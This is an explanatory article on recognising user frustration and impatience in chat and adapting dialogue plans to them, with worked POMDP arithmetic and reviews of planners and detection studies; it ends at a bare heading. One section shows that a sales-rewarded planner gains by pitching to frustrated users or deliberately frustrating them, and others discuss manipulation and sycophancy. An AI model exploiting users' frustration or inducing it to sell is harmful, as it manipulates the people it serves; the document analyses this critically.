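# Recognising frustration and impatience in conversation and adapting a dialogue plan to them

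## Frustration, impatience and dialogue plans: the basic ideas

A conversational agent is a program that talks or writes with people, usually to get something done for them. Some also try to infer from a person's messages whether that person is frustrated or in a hurry, and adjust their next step accordingly.

Suppose that Maria writes to a dental clinic's booking assistant. She needs a check-up and can only come after six. The assistant offers Tuesday at 2:15. "I said after six," Maria writes. The assistant apologises and offers Wednesday at eleven. "After 6," she replies. The assistant then asks whether she would like to add a cleaning. "No," she types, and a minute later she closes the window. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, describe nearly the same case from a booking system that their company runs. The caller can only come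 after 6 p.m., but the system misses this and suggests the next free slot. Neither Maria nor that caller uses openly negative words.

### Four states that look alike

Frustration is the negative state that arises when something blocks a person's goal, often after repeated failures. The assistant has blocked Maria's goal twice. Frustration is common. Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, had 234 people log every frustrating episode during an hour at their computers, and on average they lost between 11% and 20% of the hour to these episodes. Maria needs the obstacle removed, so the assistant could search only evening slots or pass her to a receptionist.

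Impatience is the wish to finish sooner than the conversation allows, and it can occur without anger or any failure. The assistant gets a second patient Tom's requests right the first time, but then asks for his date of birth, insurer, reason for the visit and preferred type of reminder while his train pulls into the station. Tom's replies are as short as Maria's, but he wants fewer questions, and an apology would only use up more of his time.

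In *On (Im)Patience*, Kate Sweeny (2024) treats impatience as a distinct emotion that people feel when they face a delay they find objectionable, and that makes them want to hurry things along. She and her collaborators asked more than 1,400 people how they would feel in various familiar waits. People reported more impatience when the wait was unpleasant, when somebody was to blame for it, and when it ran longer than expected. The length of the wait itself had no clear effect. People also reported more impatience over a job application with no timeline than over one with a clear timeline. If that carries over to chat, telling Tom that two questions remain might have some of the same effect as dropping one, though answers about imagined waits are weak evidence for a design rule.

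Psychologists do not always separate the two states this sharply. Hertzum and Hornbæk, for instance, count an unexpected delay as a cause of frustration. The distinction is still useful for an agent, because Maria needs a repair and Tom needs speed.

Anger usually involves a culprit. According to *From outrage to action*, a paper on political anger, people become angry when they feel sure who caused a harm and believe it was intentional. *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion* notes that psychologists have also found anger without a culprit. In an example from Sweeny, an employee admits to missing a deadline. The manager may feel anger if others suffer for it, or disappointment if the lapse is out of character, and will probably feel impatience only if it keeps happening. Maria can be frustrated without being angry at anyone. If she comes to believe that the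 clinic installed the assistant to keep patients off the phone, an evening slot may no longer be enough, and she may want an explanation or somebody to complain to.

Dissatisfaction is a person's judgement that a reply did not meet their need, whether or not they show it. Maria was dissatisfied with the 2:15 offer, probably before she felt much. People can be dissatisfied but calm, and then a better answer is enough, perhaps after one question about what was missing. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues warn that translating satisfaction levels into frustration is error-prone.

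### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Maria feels something, she expresses some of it in what she types, and an observer perceives something in the text. The observer may be a program, or a person who labels conversations for researchers. Her words may not match what she feels, and the observer may misread them.

People hide their feelings. Sweeny describes patience as a way of regulating impatience, and one way to do this is to suppress the outward signs, so a person can look patient while feeling quite impatient. People also differ in how strongly an obstacle affects them. In *Negative emotionality and behavioral inhibition are associated with subjective frustration*, people prone to negative emotion reported more frustration after a task designed to frustrate them. Observers also disagree about what they see. When three in-house experts marked conversations as frustrated or not for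 Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

This is why a detector can be right about what a person expressed and wrong about what they felt. Developers usually train and test detectors against observers' labels. Suppose Maria was calm and typed short replies because she was holding a toddler. If an observer labels her "frustrated" and the detector agrees, developers count the result as correct. Or suppose a frustrated man thanks the assistant politely but decides never to use it again. If the observer and the detector both label him "not frustrated", nobody will discover the error unless somebody asks him how he felt.

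The evidence for signs of impatience is even weaker. Sweeny proposes that impatient people fidget, snap and behave rudely, but lists no evidence yet for that part of the theory.

### Cues in text

Most of the cues in this table appear in the instructions Hernandez Caralt and colleagues gave a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) to use it as a detector. Capital letters are an addition from typed chat, since a transcript of a phone call doesn't show shouting.

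| Cue | Example | What else can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing or insults | "Stupid robot" | Habit, or a joke |
| Repetition | "After 6," for the second time | The assistant asked the same thing twice |
| Rephrasing | "Evening, so not 2:15" | The person is adding detail |
| Correction or rejection | "No, I said after six" | Ordinary haggling over a time |
| Shorter messages | "No" | A small keyboard, or a yes-or-no question |
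| Capital letters | "AFTER SIX" | Emphasis, or a stuck key |
| Request for a human | "Can I talk to someone?" | A preference from the start |
| Silence or leaving | Maria closes the window | The person has what they came for |

Swearing is the easiest cue to search for, but a detector that relies on it misses people like Maria. Rejections are also an unreliable cue, because somebody choosing an appointment may reject four proposed times in a row without minding. Every method that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tried raised false alarms in long negotiations like this. Short messages are a weak sign by themselves, because callers are terse with machines anyway. The average turn in the researchers' data was 3.1 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Maria's drop from her opening sentence to "No" is probably more informative than the "No" alone. Frustrated callers sometimes stay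 on the line and contented ones hang up, so the researchers labelled their conversations by hand.

None of these cues separates Maria from Tom, since both type "No". Earlier in the conversation, Maria had two failed offers and Tom had none, so a detector that looks only at the latest message has little chance of telling frustration from impatience.

A detector's recall is the share of frustrated messages that it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are right. If 40 messages in a log are frustrated and a detector raises 50 alarms, 30 of them correct, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. A clinic that transfers every flagged patient to its one receptionist will care a good deal about precision. If an alarm only leads to a shorter question, false alarms do little harm and recall matters more.

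### From a cue to a plan

A dialogue plan, or policy, is the rule or search an agent uses to choose its next conversational move, taking later moves into account. A move might be a question, an offer, a confirmation, an apology or a transfer to a human. The clinic's assistant could have a simple plan: ask for the day, ask for the time, offer a slot, suggest an extra, confirm, book.

Choosing a tone for one reply is a smaller adjustment than changing the dialogue plan. "I'm so sorry, that must be annoying! How about Wednesday at eleven?" is warmer than the reply Maria got, but it still doesn't offer her an evening appointment. Changing the plan would mean dropping the question about the cleaning and searching only for times after six. If the clinic had nothing that late, the assistant would tell her so and offer to connect her with the receptionist.

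Looking ahead matters because a move that pleases the user now can cause more trouble later. Skipping the confirmation saves Tom one turn, but it also raises the chance that the assistant books the wrong Thursday, and sorting that out would take him far longer than answering the question.

The agent cannot observe anybody's mood, so a careful plan uses a belief state, meaning the probabilities the agent assigns to things it cannot observe. After Maria says "After 6" a second time, the agent might assign a 70% probability to her being frustrated, 20% to her only being in a hurry, and 10% to neither. It can choose what to do without settling on one of these. For example, transferring her to the receptionist may be worthwhile if the probability of frustration is 70%, but a waste of everyone's time if it is 20%. The agent could also ask Maria whether she would rather speak to someone. This would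 give it more information, but she may already have had enough of questions.

To compare such options, an agent needs a reward, which is the number that training or planning maximises. A developer might give 20 points for a correct booking and subtract one for each turn. The reward determines how the agent uses its estimate of frustration. An agent rewarded for bookings uses it to fix the problem sooner, while one rewarded for minutes spent in the app would use it to work out when Maria is about to leave and what might keep her there.

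Trying out bad plans on real patients is slow and unkind, so developers often start with a user simulator, a program that plays the user so that an agent can practise or be tested. The simulator is now usually a language model.

### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by any means, including good reasons. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) note in *Online Manipulation* that many authors use the word this broadly, but they themselves reserve it for giving people reasons they can weigh. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning, often without their noticing. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and the answer affects which chatbot tactics count as manipulation.

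Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, and an emotion should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these away from its ideal. An assistant would do this if it alarmed Maria about losing a slot that nobody else wanted.

Susser and colleagues object that this misses what is distinctive about manipulation, which they think is hidden influence. Suppose a woman ought not to drink, and some friends tempt her by parading martinis in front of her. She can see what they are doing, and the choice is still hers. Other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she stays sober. On the hidden-influence account, only the second group has manipulated her, even though she made the decision she thinks is better.

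In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Noggle raises a difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people readily call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept that such open pressure is not manipulation. On their account, a person who gives in to an open guilt trip has either been coerced by irresistible pressure or acted on a bad reason. That seems unconvincing for a chatbot that meets every goodbye with reproach. The user can see what is going on and may still stay for no good reason.

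There are several rival accounts of manipulation. Some philosophers treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. In a newer theory, from 2025, Noggle explains both pressure and trickery as ways of inducing a mistake. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will succeed, and sorts cases by how closely they resemble clear ones. Michael Klenk faults manipulators for not caring whether their method shows the other person any reason to act.

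Klenk's view works better for programs, because carelessness describes their case fairly well. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intends to hide the influence. But an algorithm that tries many messages and keeps whichever sells most may end up using tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a salesman, even though nobody intended to hide anything.

None of these accounts makes it wrong in itself to notice an emotion or respond to it, but the same cue can be used for opposite purposes. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. They describe two replies that both depend on recognising this loneliness. A chatbot with a hidden incentive to increase dependence offers itself as the one place the user can always come to, while a chatbot without that incentive gives supportive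 advice that preserves the user's independence.

Impatience works the same way. Sweeny observes that it can lead people to rush and cut corners. An agent that knows Tom is in a hurry can drop two questions, or it can put a pre-ticked paid extra on the last screen, when he is least likely to check. More accurate mood detection improves both uses equally. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues define online manipulation partly by its targeting of people's decision-making vulnerabilities, and a mood detector is well suited to finding them.

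Sycophancy, a related fault, is agreeing with or pleasing a person at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If the assistant calms Maria by promising her a half past six appointment at a clinic that closes at five, she will feel better at first but find the clinic closed when she arrives.

### Where the field came from

The computer scientist Rosalind Picard named this line of research with a 1995 paper, *Affective Computing*, and a 1997 book of the same title. She proposed that computers should recognise people's emotions and adapt to them, and much of the early work relied on cameras, microphones and skin sensors. In 2002 Picard and two colleagues tested whether a program could ease frustration that a computer had caused. Telephone dialogue systems made frustration a commercial concern, because callers who got stuck tended to hang up. Also in 2002, Jeremy Ang and colleagues published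 a method for detecting annoyance and frustration from prosody (the pitch, loudness and timing of speech).

In typed chat there is no voice to hear, so a system has to detect frustration from the words alone. Some companies relied on keyword lists. The one that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues describe, still in use in 2024, consisted mainly of profanity, insults and words for negative emotions. They found that language models did far better when given a description of frustration and the whole conversation. A language model can also choose the next move and write the reply. An agent built that way may have no separate dialogue plan for an engineer to inspect.

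## Formal models of planning around a person's frustration

Engineers were modelling dialogue plans mathematically long before language models could hold a conversation. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a general model of choosing actions when some relevant information can't be observed directly. It shows which parts of a plan an estimate of frustration can change, and newer planners still use many of its components.

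### A conversation as a decision process

*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes how a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a conversation. At each turn the conversation is in some state, which includes facts the agent cannot observe, such as what the person wants. The agent takes an action, such as asking a question, and receives a reward. The state may then change, and the agent gets an observation, such as the output of a speech recogniser, which is only a noisy clue to the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so if two earlier failures still matter, the state has to include them.

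In symbols, the agent's belief state gives each state s a probability b(s). After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each state s′:

new b(s′) = η × P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum on the right updates the old belief to allow for changes of state. Multiplying by P(o | s′, a) then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1.

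For every belief, the best policy picks the action with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for this turn and r₁ the reward for the next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count, and at γ = 0 only the current turn counts.

Nobody can compute the best policy exactly for a realistic system. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized system can easily have more than ten billion states, and as many actions and observations. Developers therefore approximate the best policy. One training method that Young and colleagues describe needs about 100,000 simulated conversations.

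### Emotion in the state, the reward or the wording

Bui, Zwiers and colleagues (2010), in *Affective Dialogue Management Using Factored POMDPs*, make emotion part of the POMDP's state. Their smallest example is a tutoring agent whose student is in either a good or a bad mood. Comforting the student earns 10 points if the mood is bad and loses 10 if it is good. Encouraging the student earns 5 points if the mood is good and loses 10 if it is bad. The agent can also check the mood with a detector that is right 90% of the time, but each check loses 1 point.

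If only one move remains, comforting is better than encouraging once the probability of a bad mood exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Between 40% and 45%, both have an expected loss of more than a point, so checking is the least bad option. Checking is more useful when more moves remain, because the agent can use what it learns.

The researchers also tested a larger model on a simulated rescue worker in a tunnel, who needs a route out and must tell the system which of three places it starts from. Stress makes the worker give wrong answers, more often to open questions than to yes-or-no confirmations. A policy that tracked stress scored higher than one that ignored it when stress affected the answers, and the same when it didn't. Knowing a person's mood improves a plan only if the mood changes what the person will do, or if the reward depends on the mood itself.

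The test favoured the planner because the simulated worker followed the same probabilities that the planner assumed. In the model, the agent's mistakes can also raise stress, but Bui and colleagues set that effect to zero for the comparison, so the agent was adapting to stress that it could neither cause nor relieve. Tracking emotion also increases the amount of computation. In a restaurant-information system, it raised the number of states from over 300 million to over 600 million.

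The reward can also include emotion. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) starts from a sociological theory that people try to keep events in line with shared feelings about social roles. Survey respondents rate how good, powerful and active each role seems. A professor scores 1.7, 1.8 and 0.5 on scales from −4.3 to 4.3. A professor who yells at a student seems less nice and more agitated than usual. The mismatch is the sum of the squared differences between the usual ratings and the new impression, and the theory assumes that people find a large mismatch unpleasant. An agent built on this model weighs progress on the task against its emotional alignment with the person, so it might give up a little speed to avoid treating someone jarringly. The more recent training methods LUSTER and RLVER also reward agents for users' emotional reactions.

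The easiest option is to let the person's emotion affect only the system's wording, but this leaves a faulty plan unchanged. In Maria's case, the system apologised more warmly but still offered her eleven o'clock.

An agent can include frustration in both its state and its reward. If frustration is in the state but not the reward, the agent will respond to it only where it affects something else the agent is rewarded for, such as a booking. If frustration is in the reward but the state has no estimate of it, training might make the agent more agreeable in general, but the agent could not treat an annoyed person differently from a calm one.

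### Ask, or book?

In this invented example, a travel assistant is booking a train for someone who may be frustrated. The assistant initially puts the probability that they are frustrated at 0.2. A frustrated person sends a terse reply with probability 0.6, and a calm person does so with probability 0.15. The person's mood stays the same over the next few turns.

The person replies "Fine." The probability that they are frustrated and terse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that they are calm and terse is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. These are equal, so the belief that they are frustrated rises from 0.2 to 0.5. After a second terse reply, the two probabilities are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, so the belief rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.075) = 0.8.

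That second step treats the two replies as independent evidence, which is often wrong. Someone who always writes tersely would raise the belief to 0.8 just as fast. So would Tom, the dental patient with a train to catch, because this model has no separate state for impatience.

The assistant also assigns an 80% probability to its guess at the travel date. A right booking is worth 10 points, a wrong one −20, and a person who leaves is worth 0. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking about the date loses 1 point and makes a frustrated person leave with probability 0.8, but anyone who stays supplies the right date. If p is the probability of frustration, asking has an expected value of 10 × (1 − 0.8p) − 1 = 9 − 8p. Asking is better when p is below 0.625, so the assistant should ask after one terse reply and book after two.

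In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent makes this kind of choice by estimating how much the answer to a question would improve its decision. It subtracts a fixed penalty per question and asks only if the remainder is positive. In the train example, the answer would improve the result from 4 points to 10, so with a fixed penalty of 1 the assistant would ask whether or not the person was frustrated. Its choice changes in that example only because the penalty is larger when the person is frustrated.

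The assistant can also book the likely date, state its assumption and make the booking easy to change: "Booked for Thursday the 12th. Wrong day? Reply CHANGE." Suppose three in four people with a wrong booking notice and correct it, for a result worth 8 after the bother of correcting it, and the rest keep the wrong booking, which is worth −20. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 20) = 8.2, whatever the person's mood.

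| Probability of frustration | Ask about the date | Book at once | Book, state the date, allow changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 4 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 4 | 8.2 |

On these numbers, the reversible booking always beats a silent one, and it beats asking once p is above 0.1. This advantage depends on people catching the mistake. At p = 0.2, the reversible booking is worth 4 + 5.6q, where q is the share of people who notice the mistake, so asking is better when fewer than about 61% notice. Somebody in a rush may not read the message, and reading it wouldn't help if the ticket is non-refundable.

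### Other ways to adapt

The same comparison works for other moves. The examples are again from the dental clinic, where Maria has had two useless offers and Tom is in a hurry.

| Adaptation | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions | Tom gets the default reminder | The default is wrong for him |
| Answer first | "Nothing after six this week." Details follow | The person stops reading before an important condition |
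| One apology | "Sorry, I missed that you need an evening." | It delays the repair, or replaces it |
| A change of method | Maria sees all the evening slots at once | The new method is no better, and she has to start again |
| Asking directly | "Is it the time that's wrong, or something else?" | One more question may be one too many |
| Handing over to a human | The receptionist takes over | Maria waits in a queue and has to repeat herself |

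Asking people directly about their mood can produce a worse result than not asking. In the train booking example with p = 0.5, if the only options are asking about the date and booking at once, knowing the mood for certain would raise the expected result from 5 points to 6.5. But if asking "Are you frustrated?" loses a point and drives away 80% of frustrated people, the expected result falls to 3.9. A detector is appealing largely because it reads replies people were sending anyway, and so avoids these losses.

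When a system should hand over to a person depends on how valuable the staff's time is. In the tunnel example, Bui and colleagues deducted 3 points for connecting the worker to a human operator and 10 for a wrong route, while a right route earned 10. With those values, a handover scores better on average than a guess whenever the system's confidence is below 35%. A clinic with one receptionist might set a larger penalty for handovers.

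The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the outcome of a task depended on when an interruption came, and others that measured how hard it is to recover from a badly timed one. Tom might not mind a question about his insurer at the start of the chat but find it intolerable while he is boarding.

### The same estimate, used to sell

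Suppose the assistant has the same belief about the train passenger but a different goal. It earns 10 points for selling a seat upgrade and loses 3 for every pitch, because pitches put people off the company. Suppose also that calm people accept 20% of the time and frustrated people 50%, perhaps because frustrated people will click anything to be finished. These numbers are also invented. A pitch to a calm person is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 points, and a pitch to a frustrated person is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 points.

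At the starting belief of 0.2, a pitch has an expected value of −0.4, so the assistant should hold back. The expected value rises to 0.5 after one terse reply and 1.4 after two. The planner therefore does better by waiting for a sign of frustration. Pitching to everyone immediately loses an average of 0.4 points per person, while pitching only to those whose first reply is terse gains an average of 0.12. A perfect mood detector would raise that gain to 0.4.

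A plan can score even higher by causing frustration. If a pointless "checking availability" delay raises the share of frustrated people from 20% to 50%, and they all stay, pitching to everyone scores 0.5 points per person, about four times as much as waiting for a terse reply. But if 80% of the frustrated people left, as they do when questioned in the booking example, the same plan would lose 0.3 points per person.

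This arithmetic proves that a planner has an incentive to find frustrated people, or to frustrate more people, when frustrated people are more likely to do what it is rewarded for, even if its goal does not mention frustration. It does not prove that any real system acts this way, and frustrated customers may well buy less. A planner would also need a move that causes frustration, and either a model or enough experience to connect that move with sales.

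One remedy is to subtract points for frustration. A penalty of 2 points for every frustrated person would make the delay not worthwhile. But it would not protect people who are already frustrated, because the penalty applies whether or not the assistant makes its pitch, and the pitch still gains 2 points. Protecting them requires a rule about the action itself, such as a ban on selling while the estimate of frustration is high.

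### How current planners search for a move

Planners built on language models mostly try out moves on a simulated user instead of using hand-written probabilities. The usual tests involve emotional support, tutoring, asking for a charity donation, or haggling over a price.

A learned policy does this trial and error in advance. In *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025), a language model names the user's emotion at each turn and proposes four candidate moves. A small network scores each move given the conversation and the emotions so far, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. The network learns from simulated conversations in which a language model grades every move for progress and emotional fit, so emotion is part of both the state and the reward.

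With emotion tracking on, DialogXpert's success rate in emotional support rose from 96.1% to 98.8%, and the average conversation shrank from 3.08 turns to 2.31. In tutoring, success rose from 94.3% to 99.5%. The support test had 130 cases, so the gain in success amounts to three or four conversations. The same language model played the agent, the user and the grader, which probably makes the user's emotions easier to recognise and respond to than a real person's. Human evaluation was less decisive. Four annotators who compared 20 support conversations with those of an older learned policy preferred DialogXpert overall in 51% of judgements and the older policy in 41%.

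Tree search does its trial and error during the conversation. Before each reply, the planner simulates possible continuations and spends more effort on the branches that turn out well. Rakib and colleagues estimate that one such planner makes about 30 language-model calls per move, compared with four for theirs. The person has to wait while the planner runs these simulations, which matters if they are impatient.

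Nested rollouts are another way to search. A rollout is a simulated conversation played through to its end. The planner in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs a batch of rollouts and keeps the best. It then gives more weight to the moves in that conversation and less to the others, so later rollouts resemble it more closely. In the two-level version, each attempt at the upper level is a complete search like this. With ten attempts per level, the planner may simulate 100 conversations before each real reply, although it can stop early.

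In the donation test, the one-level planner took 239 seconds, tree search took 636 and the two-level planner took 1,039. A language-model judge rated the two-level planner's replies above plain ChatGPT's 77% of the time, compared with 59% for tree search. The two-level planner also succeeded in every simulated support, tutoring and haggling conversation.

The planner's reward is 1 for success minus 0.001 for each turn, with no term for emotion. Ten extra questions therefore reduce the expected reward only as much as a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of success. Whether such a planner adapts to impatience depends almost entirely on whether the simulated user leaves the conversation when impatient.

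*UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a profile of the user's personality and decision-making style to the rehearsals. Its two-level planner needed an average of 3.25 turns to succeed in emotional support, compared with 4.17 for the earlier version with the same language model, though the simulated users were different. The search is given the profile, but a real assistant would have to guess it. A fixed profile is also a poor guide to frustration, since two bad offers caused Maria's, whatever her personality.

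Cognitive-state planners deal with this by modelling a mind that changes during the conversation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, describe the user's beliefs, desires and intentions in sentences, and add numbers for receptivity, confidence and how positive the person feels. The designer also writes down a target state. For emotional support it is a less distressed person with a constructive intention, and for the charity task it is a receptive person who intends to donate. At each turn the agent earns

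reward = w₁ × progress towards the target − w₂ × (error in the estimated state)²

where the weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance. Progress counts from the user's own starting point, so someone who begins far from the target can still earn the agent points. "Error" means disagreement with another model that estimates the user's state. Nobody asked a person how they felt.

The formula rewards moving someone's mind in the direction the designer chose, but has no term for whether good reasons moved it. Liu and colleagues partly make up for this by also training the simulated user, rewarding it for resisting and for responding rationally, to keep it from agreeing to everything. In the donation task, a small model trained this way succeeded with 86% of ordinary simulated users and 79% of harder ones, compared with 62% and 58% for a version trained only to imitate example conversations.

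When the researchers counted only successes that also met a requirement for rational behaviour, the success rate fell from 86% to 56%. In haggling with ordinary simulated users, it fell from 69% to 7%. A planner that looks persuasive in simulation may succeed mainly because the simulated users give in for no good reason.

In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) also give their simulated user explicit beliefs and emotions. During training, a separate network uses this hidden state to score the agent's moves, while the agent sees only the conversation. The method gives separate credit for the choice of move and for its wording. In the donation task, it succeeded 46% of the time. Success fell to 44% without the hidden state and more sharply, to 38%, without the separate credit. The 38% rate was lower than before this training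 began.

They also reran DialogXpert with their own simulated users and a stronger language model, GPT-5.5. It won a donation in 45% of conversations, the same rate as GPT-5.5 without a planner. The two performed almost equally well in emotional support, and DialogXpert did slightly worse in haggling. Rakib and colleagues had reported 91% success on the donation task with a smaller model and their own simulated users. The two teams measured success differently, but such a large gap suggests that the choice of simulated user can matter more than the choice of planner.

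In both tasks, training also shifted the agent's behaviour towards what the reward favoured. In emotional support, softening moves rose from 43% to 54% of all moves. In the donation task, moves that push the conversation towards a commitment rose from 26% to 34%. Pressing for a donation is not the same as exploiting somebody's frustration, but Ma and colleagues warn that optimised persuasion could exert undue influence on real users. They also warn against taking their simulated states as reliable estimates of what real people feel.

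## Tests of detection on labelled conversations and recordings

All the planners described so far need an estimate of how the person feels. Researchers measure the accuracy of these estimates by running detectors on recorded conversations and comparing the results with labels that people assigned.

### How a detection test works

Researchers collect conversations and decide whether the detector should judge single messages, spoken turns or whole conversations. Someone labels each item as frustrated or not. They then run the detector on items that were not used to train it and count how often its output matches the labels.

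A detector's score depends on what the labels cover. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) screened about 250,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude for any friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment, and flagged 49.7% of them. *Real-Time Mitigation of Negative Emotion in Customer Care Calls* (Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani, 2026) found clear negative emotion in fewer than 1% of a random sample of calls to automated customer-care lines. Both figures may be right, because people often run into friction without getting upset, for example when they have to clarify a question they worded vaguely.

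Upset callers are rare, so researchers usually choose conversations that are likely to contain some, and how they choose them also affects the score. Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani built two test sets from real calls. The first contained calls in which the system seemed to have misunderstood the caller, plus some random calls. The second contained utterances the company had already labelled for swearing or anger, plus some neutral and friendly ones. One of their speech models found 95% of the negative utterances in the second set. It found only 46% in the first, where some callers expressed their irritation in a plain "yes" or "no", but that figure is a better guide to how the model would perform on real calls.

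### Outside labels and self-reports

Most tests use labels from outside annotators. In a few, users report how they felt or whether a reply satisfied them, and these reports often differ from annotators' labels.

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, compared how participants and annotators labelled emotions in customer-service chats. The 179 participants typed requests to what seemed to be an automated agent, but a human wrote the replies and steered some chats towards a bad ending. Each participant later labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three annotators labelled the same messages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.61, but their agreement with the participants was only 0.21 on average. Of the messages that either a participant or an annotator labelled as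 angry, both chose that label for 23%. For annoyance, the overlap was 15%.

Hidden feelings cannot explain all of this, because mild irritation is also hard for observers to label. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.32 for annoyance, compared with 0.55 for anger.

Language models have the same difficulty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who had labelled their own emotions. Six human annotators and five language models then labelled each post. Agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The language models did somewhat better than the human annotators, finding about half of the emotions the writers reported, while the humans found 25% to 30%. The annotators and models had to choose from 27 emotions and "neutral", which is harder than answering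 yes or no about frustration, so a frustration detector might do better.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained speech models on observers' labels and tested them on speakers' own ratings. In spontaneous monologues, the models' agreement with speakers was about 0.3 on how positive or negative the speakers felt, where 1 is perfect, and about zero on how calm or excited they felt. Agreement on positive and negative feeling rose to around 0.8 for the statements that mattered most to the speaker. This finding needs checking because a language model judged which statements those were, but it suggests that detection may work better when a lot is at stake for the caller.

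Self-reports also have flaws. People may forget that a chatbot annoyed them, or may not want to admit it. Their answers also depend on when they are asked. In the recordings that El-Tawil and colleagues used, actors who rated themselves after watching their own performance agreed with observers fairly well, while speakers who rated themselves straight after talking agreed with observers much less. This may be because people who watch a recording of themselves judge it as an observer would, though acted emotion is also easier to recognise.

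The right label depends on what the dental clinic wants to know. It should ask Maria whether she got what she needed, but labels from outside observers are suitable for judging whether a good receptionist would have stepped in.

### From prosody to language models

Early detectors relied on the voice. In *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog*, Ang, Dhillon and colleagues (2002) trained a model on the prosody of people talking to computers. It separated neutral utterances from annoyed or frustrated ones about as accurately as human labellers agreed with each other, and was more accurate when it only had to pick out the frustrated ones. The words were a relatively poor guide, even with a correct transcript. Exaggerated pronunciation, which people often use with a machine that has misheard them, was not a good sign of emotion either.

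Language models can extract far more information from the words. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues compared several kinds of detector on 555 conversations from one week of their company's booking and call-routing system. The table includes the language models GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1, from Meta.

| Method | Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Each user message | 100% | 1% |
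| Sentiment tool | Last user message | 51% | 58% |
| Sentiment tool | Whole conversation | 34% | 92% |
| Breakdown detector | Whole conversation | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole conversation | 92% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, two examples | Whole conversation | 75% | 96% |

About a third of the conversations showed frustration, so the keyword list found roughly two of the 180 frustrated conversations. Keyword lists are still used because they are fast and need little computation, and Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code uses one.

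A sentiment tool, which classifies text as positive or negative, flagged about nine in ten conversations when it was given each one whole. This was hardly better than flagging at random. The dialogue system's apologies distorted the tool's results, and the tool didn't treat a repeated request as a sign of trouble.

The breakdown detector uses measures such as repetition, rephrasing and conversation length, rather than emotion. It missed more than half of the frustrated conversations, but most of its alarms were correct. The comparison is slightly biased in its favour because the researchers fitted it to their own data but used the sentiment tool without adjusting it.

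GPT-4o's advantage came largely from context. Its score, an average of its performance on frustrated and on calm conversations, fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it was given only the last message. It also did poorly on conversations of three turns or fewer, which offer little context. Adding two examples to its instructions made it much less likely to flag frustration, so a developer who edits the prompt may have to test the detector again. The company's experts labelled the conversations without asking the callers, so the 96% is recall only of frustration the experts noticed.

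Some developers have the language model identify particular signals instead of giving a single verdict. The detector in *TRACE* (2026) looks for signs of dissatisfaction such as corrections, repeated requests and giving up. Ordinary code then multiplies the model's confidence in each signal by a fixed weight and keeps the largest product. Corrections have a weight of 1, repeated requests and attempts to repair a misunderstanding have 0.8, and giving up and expressing frustration have 0.5.

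Suppose the model is 70% confident that "No, I said after six" is a correction and 90% confident that "this is hopeless" expresses frustration. The correction scores 0.7 and the complaint 0.45. That ranking makes sense for dissatisfaction, since a correction shows that the reply was wrong, while a person may be complaining about something else. But the code keeps only the largest product, so several weak signs never add up to a strong one, as they probably should in Maria's case.

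### Dissatisfaction that users reported themselves

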